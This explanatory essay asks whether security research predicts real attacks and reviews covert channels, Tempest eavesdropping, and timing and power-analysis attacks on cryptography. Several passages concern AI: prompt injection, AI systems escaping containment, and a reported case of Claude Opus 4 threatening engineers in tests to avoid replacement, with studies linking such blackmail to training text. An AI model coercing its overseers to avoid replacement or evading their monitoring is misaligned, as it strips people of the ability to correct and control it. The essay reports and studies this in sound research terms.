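# Does early theoretical security research predict real attacks on AI systems?

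## How to tell whether security research predicted an attack

Computer security research studies how people make computers leak data or do things their owners never allowed, and how to stop them. Researchers often publish attacks, and sometimes build them, before anyone outside the laboratory is known to have tried them. Criminals or spies later use some of these attacks, while others go unused for decades. Occasionally, a real attack occurs that no paper had described.

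Researchers have also published theories about how people might attack AI systems and how an AI system might escape the limits its developers set. How much weight these theories deserve depends partly on how earlier security theories fared, and that record goes back to 1973, which is long enough to check. Checking it requires some vocabulary and a scoring method, but the field has no agreed method. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and found little clarity about what that would mean.

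### The basic terms

Confinement means keeping a program from passing information, or acting, outside the limits set for it. The term goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). For AI systems, the usual word is containment. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code or an AI agent.

A confined program can still leak information. Suppose a program that handles secrets may not send anything to a program that lacks clearance, but the two share a disk with a fixed quota. The first program either fills the quota or leaves some room, and the second finds out which by trying to write a file. Each attempt carries one bit. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls learning of this trick just after proving mathematically that the system satisfied its security model.

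The disk quota is a covert channel, a deliberate leak through something not designed for communication. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, specifies that a *covert channel* involves two cooperating parties and a breach of the system's security policy. A side channel is an accidental leak, in which an attacker works out a secret from by-products of normal operation without help from anyone inside. NIST's entry for *side channel* lists execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as such by-products. An attacker using a side channel only needs a way to measure the victim's normal operation, whereas a covert channel requires first planting a program inside the system to find the valuable data, encode it and send it slowly to a receiver.

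A threat model is the set of assumptions about who attacks, what they can reach and what they want. Even a mathematical proof of security depends on one. Researchers formally proved that information in seL4, the kernel (or core) of an operating system, flows only where the security policy permits. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) recounts that Spectre, a side channel in the processor, violated this property five years later. The proof's logic was sound, but its model of the machine left out the way the processor leaked information.

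A proof of concept is a working demonstration by researchers, without hostile use. "In the wild" means used against real systems without their owners' permission. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission before a flaw is listed. Failed attempts count, including attacks on decoy machines, but scanning, research and proofs of concept do not. This test suits software flaws better than leaks, because an eavesdropper who picks up radio signals from across the street runs no code on the target. A test for leaks should keep only the requirements of reliable evidence and missing permission.

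### Three situations that people run together

In the oldest of these situations, a person attacks a computer. The person may use AI as a tool, but that changes the situation less than it seems to. For example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The target of that breach was still an ordinary computer system, and the intent was still human.

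A person can also attack an AI system. NIST (2025) classifies such attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is in effect a catalogue of threat models. MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, catalogues these attacks separately in ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes rehearsals of one such attack, prompt injection, against company chatbots. In prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads.

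An AI system can also act against its own confinement, or against the people who oversee it, without an outside attacker. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers in pre-release tests when told it could be replaced. This category also includes oversight evasion, which is behaviour that keeps an AI system's actions or reasoning from those who monitor it.

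Evidence from one situation applies only partly to another. Decades of work on covert channels may establish that two programs can signal through a shared disk, regardless of who wrote them. But a case of human espionage is almost no evidence about whether an AI system would ever try to signal that way. Some incidents combine human intent with actions by an AI. If a person tricks an AI agent into breaking out of its sandbox, the incident is better evidence about attacks on AI than about AI acting on its own, because the intent came from the person.

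### What counts as a prediction

A warning can be scored only if it could have turned out wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows how easily security warnings fail this test. One successful guess would confirm the claim that someone will guess a six-character password, but no number of years without one would refute it, because the guess may still come. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The claim is refutable only if it has a time limit. Vague conditions also make warnings impossible to refute. If an attack is predicted to succeed "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", a defender who sees no attack can always conclude that the attackers lacked motivation. A claim that a bad outcome *can* happen means only that nothing has ruled it out.

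A prediction must be published before the event and specify a mechanism, a target and a condition. "Shared computers are insecure" is too vague to qualify, but a reader can tell which later incidents would match "A program can recover an encryption key from another customer's program by timing access to memory they share, if both run on the same physical machine." Old papers almost never set a deadline, so whoever evaluates their predictions has to state one. A prediction is provisionally a false alarm if nobody has seen the attack in the wild by that deadline.

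Scoring security papers as forecasts is a little unfair to the researchers, because most of them argue that an attack is possible and few predict that anyone will attempt it. The scoring tests whether a defender who treated a paper as a forecast would have spent money well, which the researchers may never have claimed.

### Grading the outcome

Each prediction gets the highest grade it has reached on a four-step scale. From lowest to highest, the grades are: never demonstrated, demonstrated in a laboratory, serious enough to force a defence, and used in the wild.

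Two existing scales come close. In September 2025 MITRE began labelling the techniques in ATLAS by the evidence behind them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if research has shown that it works, "demonstrated" if it has been effective in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale for the severity of software flaws, has similar levels. The manual for a programming library, docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, reproduces them.

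| Grade | Evidence needed | Nearest ATLAS level | Nearest CVSS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never demonstrated | A published description only | None | Unreported |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory | A working proof of concept | Feasible or demonstrated | Proof-of-concept |
| Costly enough to force a defence | A documented redesign, delay or expense | None | None |
| Used in the wild | Reliable evidence of use without permission | Realized | Attacked |

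Neither scale measures the burden of defending a system, which is where several of the most consequential warnings had their effect. CVSS also treats a flaw as attacked by default when reliable information is missing. That is prudent for someone deciding what to repair this week, but applied to fifty years of research it would count every unknown as a successful prediction.

### Precision, recall and lead time

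Precision and recall summarise a record of predictions. Precision is the share of predicted attacks that happened, and recall is the share of real attacks that somebody had predicted.

Suppose, for example, that researchers published 20 predictions about one kind of computer between 2000 and 2010, and a scorer assessed them at the end of 2020. By then, five of the predicted attacks had appeared in the wild. Four others had not, but had forced an expensive defence. Eight had worked only in a laboratory, and three had never worked. Investigators had recorded eight distinct real attacks by the same date; these were the five predicted ones and three that no paper had described.

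- Precision = 5 / 20 = 25%
- Recall = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

Precision depends heavily on which grade counts as "happened". It rises to 9/20 (45%) if a forced defence is enough, and to 17/20 (85%) if a laboratory demonstration is enough. Readers could therefore use the same record to argue that security researchers raise false alarms or that they are nearly always right.

Improving one of the two measures also tends to worsen the other. A researcher who warns about everything will miss very few attacks but raise many false alarms. Millen describes an early case in which mathematical models of information flow overestimated the flows in a program, which led to reports of covert channels that did not exist. Which measure matters more depends on how much money and attention false alarms would waste on unnecessary defences and how much harm a breach would do.

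Lead time is the number of years between the first public description of an attack and its first demonstration or hostile use. An attack described in 2003, built in a laboratory in 2006 and used by criminals in 2014 has a lead time of three years to demonstration and eleven to hostile use. The second figure measures how long defenders had to prepare.

### What distorts the score

Hindsight inflates both recall and precision. After any incident, somebody can search thousands of papers and find one that sounds like it. In the invented example, suppose a generous reader matches one of the three missed attacks to an old paper whose prediction had counted as a false alarm. Recall rises from 62.5% to 75%, and precision from 25% to 30%. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the mechanism, target and condition from the original paper before they look at the incident. For example, the covert-channel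 literature of the 1970s should not be credited with predicting Spectre, despite the resemblance, because it was about programs that leak on purpose, whereas Spectre's victims leak unintentionally.

Successful secret attacks are harder to correct for. Lampson noted at the start that a customer can catch a program that does its job badly by its wrong answers, but a program that leaks the customer's data generally leaves no evidence. In 1960 British government scientists noticed a faint trace of the original text in the French embassy's enciphered traffic and built equipment to recover it. Any public tally of attacks would have missed this one until 1987, when a former security service officer revealed it, according to Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels*.

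Secret attacks distort the scores differently depending on whether researchers had predicted them. Suppose a newly opened archive adds three attacks to the invented record. If researchers had predicted all three, precision rises from 25% to 40% and recall rises to 73%. If they had predicted none, precision stays at 25% and recall falls to 45%. Rumours rarely contain enough detail to show which case applies. Millen wrote in 1999 that the subject of covert channels was so sensitive that for years nobody would say whether they had been used maliciously. Bob Morris, formerly of the US National Security Agency, finally answered the question at a workshop with the single word "Yes". His answer is probably good evidence that at least one such attack took place, but it gave no mechanism or target, so nobody can match the attack to a prediction. The best a scorer can do is estimate how likely the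 victims of each attack were to notice it, and treat a lack of reports as weak evidence when they probably wouldn't have.

Publishing research can contribute to the attacks it predicts, because attackers can learn from it. CISA warns that a public proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but adds that it does not show that exploitation has happened or will happen. When attackers reuse a researcher's code, the prediction has come true partly because of the paper, so the researcher deserves only partial credit for foresight.

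A paper can also prevent the attack it describes. In the late 1990s researchers discovered differential power analysis, which extracts secret keys from a chip's varying power consumption. Every smartcard then on sale was vulnerable, and Anderson says the discovery delayed their deployment in banking and elsewhere by two to three years. If few thieves went on to use this attack on bank cards, the warning may be the reason, but someone counting only real attacks would classify it as a false alarm. This is the main reason to have a separate grade for warnings that forced a defence.

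That grade records spending on defence, though, which does not prove that the danger was real. From the 1960s NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year shielding equipment against radio eavesdropping, and after the Cold War it emerged that usually nobody had been listening. The shielding may have kept listeners away, or there may have been few to begin with. Most businesses ignored the problem because shielding was difficult and expensive, yet Anderson reports almost no attacks except on high-value targets that an opponent could get close to. This suggests that governments overspent, at least on ordinary offices. It is weaker evidence about embassies, which were better targets than any business.

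Predictions about AI can also fulfil themselves because language models learn from text that includes those predictions. Anthropic came to believe that internet writing about evil, self-preserving AI was the original source of Claude's threats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains the company's reasoning that safety training had covered mostly conversation, so when the model used software tools in unfamiliar scenarios, it fell back on expectations from earlier training text, most likely science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for the model and stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is decent evidence that good stories help, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the threats, since training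 can reduce a behaviour without reversing its original cause.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked each to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI brought that down to 31%. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

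The rise to 51% is the result that bears on warnings, but it is also the least certain. It appeared only on questions for which the team had written matching documents; on a second set of questions, the rate stayed at 40%. After the usual follow-up training, the model with the 51% rate did slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text, although bad documents added late in training left a lasting increase. The filtering result held on both sets of questions, but the filter removed novels, news and research together, and nobody has yet measured the effect of the research papers alone.

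## Covert channels and radio leakage in military computing, 1973 to 1999

In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and they often ran programs written by someone else. A customer might give financial records to another user's tax program. Operating systems could already stop the program from opening the customer's other files. In 1973 Lampson wanted a way to stop it from passing on the records it had legitimately received, which he called the confinement problem.

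Armed forces had the same problem with higher stakes. They wanted people with different clearances to share a machine, but worried about Trojan horses, programs that do useful work while secretly doing something else. If someone with Secret clearance ran a Trojan horse, it could read Secret data and signal it to a program with a lower clearance.

### Lampson's leaks and his conditions for stopping them

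Lampson listed seven leaks. Four are obvious: the program can remember the data until its owner next runs it, save it in a permanent file, save it in a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. The fifth uses the customer's bill. The owner has to receive a copy, so the program can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount charged.

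The remaining two came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. One uses locks on three files to send a secret without writing it to any of them. Many systems prevented one program from writing to a file while another was reading it, so a program could affect other programs by opening a file. The receiver tries to open the first file and records a 1 if the attempt fails because the sender is holding it open, or a 0 if the attempt succeeds. The other two files act as clocks. The sender locks one to signal that a bit is ready, and the receiver locks the other to acknowledge it.

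The last leak uses the load on the machine. The sender alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and the receiver notices the system's performance change. Other users add noise, but information theory guarantees that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the sender has any effect on the system, though it may take a long time.

Lampson then set out conditions for a solution. A confined program must keep no memory between calls to it. The simplest further rule is total isolation, which bars it from calling any other program, but that is impractical because even asking the operating system for a file is a call. A looser rule lets it call programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system must be one of the trusted programs, so it must block every leak that runs through it.

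The customer decides in advance what the program may put into the billing and system-load channels. The operating system then enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. If enforcement uses too many computing resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

The weak point is having to list every channel before blocking it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system, but much of the research over the next two decades tried to find one.

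### Storage leaks and timing leaks

Researchers soon divided the leaks into two kinds. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the system records and the receiver reads it, as with the file locks. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, as with the system load. Lampson used "covert" only for leaks like the one through system load, but later writers applied it to both kinds.

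Lipner argued in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) that the existing military rules could prevent leaks through storage. A program that has read Secret data must never write anywhere that a less-cleared program can read, and designers can try to prove that an operating system enforces this rule. For timing leaks, he suggested giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, so that it cannot detect the effect of other programs. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he doubted this scheme because users also have a sense of time from outside the computer. Closing the timing leaks also seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and might be impossible where programs share hardware.

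Lipner's claim about timing has held up better than his claim about storage. Before Lipner presented his paper, Saltzer (1975) found a flaw in one of the two rules it relied on, which he described in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*. That rule gave each new file the highest classification of anything its creator had read. This protected the contents, but if other programs could detect that the files existed, a program could send them a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for them to count. Saltzer thought the other rule, the "star property", which forbids writing to a lower classification, avoided the problem.

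Millen's experience suggests that this was also too optimistic. The kernel that leaked through its disk quota was an experimental one MITRE was building for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, and his proof showed that it satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, which includes the star property. The proof covered reading and writing the objects listed in the model, such as files. The amount of quota left was a number inside the kernel that nobody had thought of as an object, so no rule applied to it.

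Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen came back with two programs running on Multics, a time-sharing system with military-style access controls. A phrase typed into one appeared in the other a few seconds later. The sending program read or skipped certain pages of a public file. The receiving program then timed its own reads of the same pages, which were faster if the sender had just read them because they were still in memory. On a busy machine at MIT, Mullen's programs sent text at about the speed of a teletype, with an occasional wrong letter.

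The working demonstration therefore came about three years after Lampson's note. It also supports Lipner's warning about lost performance. Van Vleck notes that to close a similar channel through the processor, the system would have to reserve time for highly classified programs and leave the processor idle whenever they didn't use it.

### Searching for channels on paper

By the 1980s researchers had several systematic methods of looking for covert channels, and these methods were prone to different kinds of error. Gligor (1993) compared them for the US government's National Computer Security Center in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*.

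In information-flow analysis, an analyst goes through a design or program statement by statement. The statement "set a to b" moves information from b to a. A conditional also moves information, though less obviously. If a program sets w to one value when v is zero and to another when it isn't, anyone who reads w learns something about v. The analyst gives each variable a security level, tries to prove that information never flows from a higher level to a lower one, and treats every failed proof as a possible covert channel.

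Most of the alarms raised by flow analysis were false. When analysts applied it to SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, they could not prove 68 of the formulas, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. In another case, a tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false. If each flag counts as a prediction, precision was 21% in the first case and under 1% in the second. One reason is that the analysis gives each variable inside the kernel a fixed security level, although the variable may hold Secret data at one moment and unclassified data at the next. The analysis also ignores the security checks that run in between.

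Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is much like an organised checklist. The analyst draws a table with the system's operations down the side and its shared variables along the top, marks which operations read or modify each variable, and then adds indirect reads, where an operation reads one variable whose value depends on another. Any variable that a highly cleared program can modify and a less-cleared one can read is a candidate covert channel. The table would reveal the disk quota as a candidate only if the analyst had included it among the variables.

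This method became popular because it works from ordinary manuals, but manuals are incomplete. Gligor compared a matrix drawn from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of its secure edition. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables checked, and a third for another. A more thorough analysis of the source code largely avoided both kinds of error, but took two programmer-years for that one system.

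Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, replaces the search with a test of what users can observe. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with one from user Y, and let *w/X* be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs deleted. Write Y(*w*) for the output that Y gets at the end. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

Y(*w*) = Y(*w/X*).

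In the disk-quota case, X fills the disk and Y's attempt to create a file fails. Without X's inputs, the attempt succeeds. The outputs differ, so there is a channel, and the definition covers it even if nobody thought of the quota beforehand.

This is the most satisfying of the three definitions, but in the early 1990s it was the hardest to use. It applies to an abstract machine, so the analyst must first describe the real system in that form and decide which parts of its state each user can see. Millen points out that a poor choice brings the false alarms back. Gligor adds that the work might be impractical to do by hand for a sizable system, and that no automated tools could yet do it.

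### How fast a leak had to be

The US Defense Department regulated the speed of covert channels because nobody expected to remove them all. Its criteria for rating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, came out in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985. Developers of systems in the upper classes had to search for storage channels, and in the highest two classes for timing channels as well. They then had to measure or estimate the maximum speed of each channel they found.

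The Orange Book called a leak of 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Designers were to bring channels down to 1 bit per second where they could, and to make it possible to log the use of any channel faster than 0.1. They could ignore anything slower. What these limits mean depends on the size of the secret:

| Leak rate | A 256-bit encryption key takes | A 1-megabyte image takes |
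|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

The limits make reasonable sense for images but very little for keys. A spy who has a key and can intercept the traffic encrypted with it can read the documents without smuggling them out.

Gligor conceded in the official guide that the limits lacked a good justification, and gave two examples. A system that processes 10,000 satellite images of crops might contain a channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, which Gligor judged negligible, though this assumes the spy doesn't know which 18 to take. A second system generates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. Even at 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under eleven minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit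 of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate tolerated in the first example.

Speed could also mislead in a more basic way, because capacity, the standard measure in information theory, is a long-run average, as Moskowitz and Kang (1994) pointed out in *Covert Channels*. They imagined a channel that sends its first bit in one clock tick, its second in two, its third in four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero. The channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers an error-free 4-bit message in 15 ticks. A 64-bit key would be safe from it because sending the key would take more than 10¹⁹ ticks. But their other example, a channel that sends 100 error-free bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, also has zero capacity and would leak the whole key in that first tick.

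The "small message criterion," proposed for use alongside capacity, specifies how many bits an attacker may get out, in how much time and with what accuracy. The proposal credited Robert Morris, among others, with earlier discussion of the idea. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later made a similar distinction between systems that one small, fixed leak can ruin and those that only a sustained leak can ruin. According to Purdue University's notes, the military required cryptographic components to be in hardware so that a Trojan horse could not leak keys through a covert channel.

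Slowing the channels down also reduced performance, by amounts that varied. On one VAX computer, randomly blurring the clock that programs could see reduced performance by only 5–6%. Adding noise to other shared resources could reduce it far more. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which all the users concerned must approve an update. A Trojan horse can signal a 1 by refusing and a 0 by approving. If there are 15 users and the system makes each of them refuse at random 10% of the time, then by their formulas the leak falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but a legitimate update needs almost five attempts on average. They concluded that practical systems of this kind would never be completely free of covert channels, and nobody built the one design Millen mentions that aimed to eliminate them.

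### Whether anyone used them

By 1999 covert channels had clearly reached the third grade, because they had forced a defence. Millen's only evidence of hostile use was Morris's "Yes", which is too little to give any particular prediction the top grade.

The lack of named cases proves little, because a covert channel is hard to spot even when someone is looking for it. Gligor explains that a program using one makes the same requests to the operating system as an innocent program. The sender can encrypt the stolen data first, so that nothing recognisable appears in the logs, or disguise it as noise spread over several channels. Some timing channels were impractical to log. The Orange Book required systems to be able to log the use of storage channels, but it did not require anybody to turn the logging on.

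A better reason to think that hostile use was rare is that most attackers had easier options. On an ordinary computer, users decided who could read their files, so a Trojan horse running on a user's behalf could copy the data into a file that the attacker could open. Covert channels were useful only on the few systems with strict rules against writing data to a lower classification. Even there, as Van Vleck observes, a human spy with the right clearance could memorise a secret and type it into an unclassified file. So the research described a real danger that applied to few machines, leaving aside later malware that signals across air gaps to computers with no network connection.

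### Tempest

Governments also spent heavily on a side channel, the stray radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Tempest is the military name for both spying on these signals and defending against such spying. We have much better evidence about who was listening in this case.

Governments spied through stray signals long before open research on them began. The British operation against the French embassy took place in 1960, and *Side Channels* describes the Soviet Union as proficient enough to spy on the United States, Britain and their allies this way. The US and Britain responded by moving cipher equipment in vulnerable embassies into shielded rooms. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation briefly mentioned publicly in 1967 and 1970 that computer data might leak, and the subject then became classified.

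Radio leakage returned to public view in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed how to reconstruct a computer screen's picture from a distance with a modified television set. The screens of the time drew their picture with an electron beam whose current varied with the image. Metal parts in the equipment acted as accidental aerials for some of the resulting frequencies, so the screen in effect broadcast a weak television signal. Van Eck's article demonstrated a kind of spying that governments had practised for at least 25 years, so anyone relying on open papers would have learned of it far too late. The two cases match only loosely, because the embassy leak came from a cipher machine's line and van Eck's from a screen.

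*Side Channels* puts NATO's spending on shielding at billions of dollars a year, a figure that is hard to check. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, found in *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) that nobody knew how much the Defense Department spent in total. The estimate, reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, was hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different countries and years, but the larger one probably deserves some caution.

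Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed one exception to Anderson's finding that usually nobody had been listening. According to *Side Channels*, they showed that the main American Tempest targets were diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, the US used the technique only against the handful of countries whose computers it could not infect with malware. Like covert channels, radio eavesdropping was mostly useful when simpler methods had failed.

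After the Cold War, smaller budgets led governments to consider how close a listener could get. They sorted equipment into zones by the distance at which someone could pick up a usable signal: 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 for Zone 2 and 1,200 for Zone 3. Ordinary commercial computers usually tested as Zone 2, so a base with more than 120 metres between its offices and its fence could use most of them unshielded and save expensive shielded equipment for rooms near the edge.

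## Leaks and hidden channels in cryptography, 1983 to 2015

Even a very slow leak is enough to reveal an encryption key. A device can leak its key by accident if its running time or power use varies slightly with the key. Somebody can also deliberately build the device so that its normal-looking output contains the key. Researchers published attacks of both kinds in the 1980s and 1990s, and in several cases they had a working attack from the start.

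### How timing reveals a key

RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two common public-key methods, both involve raising a number to a secret power. The device receives a number *y* and computes

*R* = *yˣ* mod *n*,

where *x* is the secret key, *n* is public and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Since *x* is hundreds of bits long, multiplying *y* by itself *x* times would take forever. The device goes through the binary digits of *x* instead. At each digit it multiplies a running result by *y* if the digit is 1, skips this if the digit is 0, and then squares the result.

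A key with more 1s therefore takes longer, so the total time gives away the number of 1s. Paul Kocher found that timing can reveal the whole key, because the time for each multiplication also depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who knows *y* can work out how long the next step would take if the next digit were 1, and how long if it were 0.

The attacker records the total time for many different values of *y*, guesses the first digit, and subtracts the predicted time for that step from each total. A correct guess removes a real source of variation, which lowers the variance of the totals by Var(*t*), the variance of the time for one step. The variance rises by the same amount if the guess is wrong, because the subtracted numbers are unrelated to the real times. The attacker keeps the better guess and moves on to the next digit, reusing the same measurements. After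 a mistake, later guesses stop reducing the variance, so the attacker knows to go back.

Kocher announced his timing attack on a mailing list on 10 December 1995, in *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS*. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, includes a test on a 120 MHz Pentium computer. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12, and the whole calculation took about 0.42 seconds. Even so, 250 timings were enough to tell the correct guess from a wrong one in 88.5% of trials.

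The lead time to a laboratory demonstration was therefore close to zero. At least one related result came earlier. According to *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018), Dick Lipton and Jeff Naughton used timing in 1993 to uncover hash functions, which decide where a program stores each item in a table. The covert-channel papers of the 1970s deserve no more credit for Kocher's attack than for Spectre. Kocher remarks that people knew timing channels could carry keys out of a secure area, but that intuition suggested accidental variations would reveal very little.

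Some obvious defences work badly. It is difficult to make every calculation take the same time, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations. Random delays help less than one might expect, since the attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, a device can be broken with 1,000 timing measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, a hundred times that of the original timings, means the attacker needs 100² times as many measurements, or 10 million. Collecting that many is probably impractical, but this level of protection is still well below normal cryptographic standards.

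Kocher preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies the incoming number by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which number the device is working on, so they can't predict how long any step should take.

### From smartcards to web servers

Kocher described the attacks on faster versions of RSA as "currently theoretical". For the next seven years, researchers aimed timing attacks mostly at smartcards and similar hardware. Many people believed that web servers were safe because other programs on the same machine would hide the tiny timing differences, and because servers used a faster version of RSA that Kocher's original method could not break.

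In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh extracted an RSA private key from a web server running OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source encryption library of its kind. In RSA, the public number *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and anyone who finds one of them can work out the private key. OpenSSL saved time by calculating separately with *p* and *q*. As a result, its decryption time changed abruptly when the number being decrypted passed *q*, because the arithmetic needed an extra subtraction much more often just below *q* than just above it.

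Brumley and Boneh used this jump to find *q* one binary digit at a time. An attacker who already knows the first few digits sends two numbers that begin with them. One number continues with 0 and the other with 1, and all their remaining digits are 0. If *q* lies between the two numbers, their decryption times differ a lot and *q*'s next digit is 0. If both numbers are below *q*, the times are similar and the digit is 1. Half the digits are enough, because an existing algorithm can calculate the rest.

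Network noise meant that a single timing was no use. For each of the two numbers, Brumley and Boneh also timed the numbers just after it, 400 values in all, and timed each value seven times. A 1,024-bit key has primes of 512 bits, so they needed 256 digits:

2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 decryptions.

The attack took about two hours and also worked across a university network, with the server half a mile away behind three routers and several switches. An attack over the wider internet would face more noise, and they estimated that it needed a network whose delays varied by less than a millisecond.

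They also found that adding six do-nothing instructions to a test program reversed the sign of the timing difference for one digit, apparently through effects on caching and other processor behaviour. A developer who tests one version of a program and finds no leak therefore can't assume that the next version is safe.

Blinding, a defence Kocher had published seven years earlier, would have stopped the attack. OpenSSL offered it as an option, but Apache's encryption module did not switch it on, and some other libraries had no defence at all. After a security alert, *Cryptographic libraries and applications do not adequately defend against timing attacks*, OpenSSL and several other libraries turned blinding on by default, which slowed RSA decryption by 2–10%.

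Timing attacks on RSA therefore reach at least the third grade, because they forced a defence, though one that added little computation. A working attack on a server came about seven years after Kocher's theoretical attack on fast RSA. Hostile use of this method should be easier to notice than a covert channel, because each guess ends in a failed connection, and a careful administrator could see about 200 of these a second for two hours.

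SSL/TLS, the protocol these servers used, has had a mathematical proof of security since the late 1990s. According to *Side Channels*, researchers have since found about one attack a year on its implementations, mostly through side channels. As with seL4 and Spectre, the proof left out the physical behaviour of the machine.

### Averaging power measurements

A smartcard draws its electricity from the terminal, so anyone who controls the terminal can measure how much the card uses. This takes only a small resistor in the power line and a digital recorder, and a suitable recorder cost less than $400 in 1999. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, shows a recording, or trace, from a card encrypting with DES, then a common cipher. The cipher's 16 rounds are clearly visible. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads secrets directly from such a trace, for example the bits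 of the key, if the card runs different instructions for a 0 than for a 1.

Differential power analysis can find a key even when nothing useful is visible in any single trace. Against DES it works as follows:

1. Record about 1,000 encryptions, keeping the power trace and the encrypted output of each.
2. Guess six bits of the key. For each output, the guess predicts the value of one bit that the card handled during the last round.
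3. Put the traces with a predicted 1 in one group and those with a predicted 0 in another. Average each group, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this for all 64 possible guesses.

If the guess is correct, the card handled a 1 in every trace of one group and a 0 in every trace of the other. Handling a 1 takes a slightly different amount of power, so the difference between the two groups' averages spikes at that moment. If the guess is wrong, the attacker has sorted the traces almost at random, so the averages are nearly the same. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traces. In one published example, the spike was about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point.

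DES has a 56-bit key, so finding it by trying every possible key would take up to 72 quadrillion attempts. With differential power analysis, an attacker can find 48 of the bits in eight groups of six, which takes 8 × 64 = 512 guesses. The attacker can then find the other eight bits by trying all 256 possibilities.

Kocher announced the method on 9 June 1998 in *Differential Power Analysis*. His company, Cryptography Research, had broken every one of the many smartcards it tested and believed that no card on the market was immune. By the time of the full paper, it had extracted keys from almost 50 products of various kinds. The claim that every card was vulnerable was therefore a reasonable extrapolation from many tests, but the company making it had patents pending on the defences, which it later licensed to most vendors of cryptographic products. Still, if the attack was mostly marketing,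 it is hard to explain why bank cards were delayed by two to three years.

Smartcard makers had some private warning of power analysis attacks. Cryptography Research's *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks* mentions a year and a half of work with card vendors on these attacks. *Side Channels* reports that smartcard makers already knew in the 1980s that information could leak through the power line, and had patented various defences. By the early 1990s, pay-television hackers and some government agencies apparently knew that they could gather information by measuring a card's current.

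The makers knew about the leak but evidently not how serious it was. According to *Side Channels*, the industry had not anticipated the differential method, which needs no detailed knowledge of the card's software. A criminal could also hide the equipment in a modified payment terminal and collect keys from cards without the customers noticing. Once the terminal was designed, each additional card would cost very little to attack.

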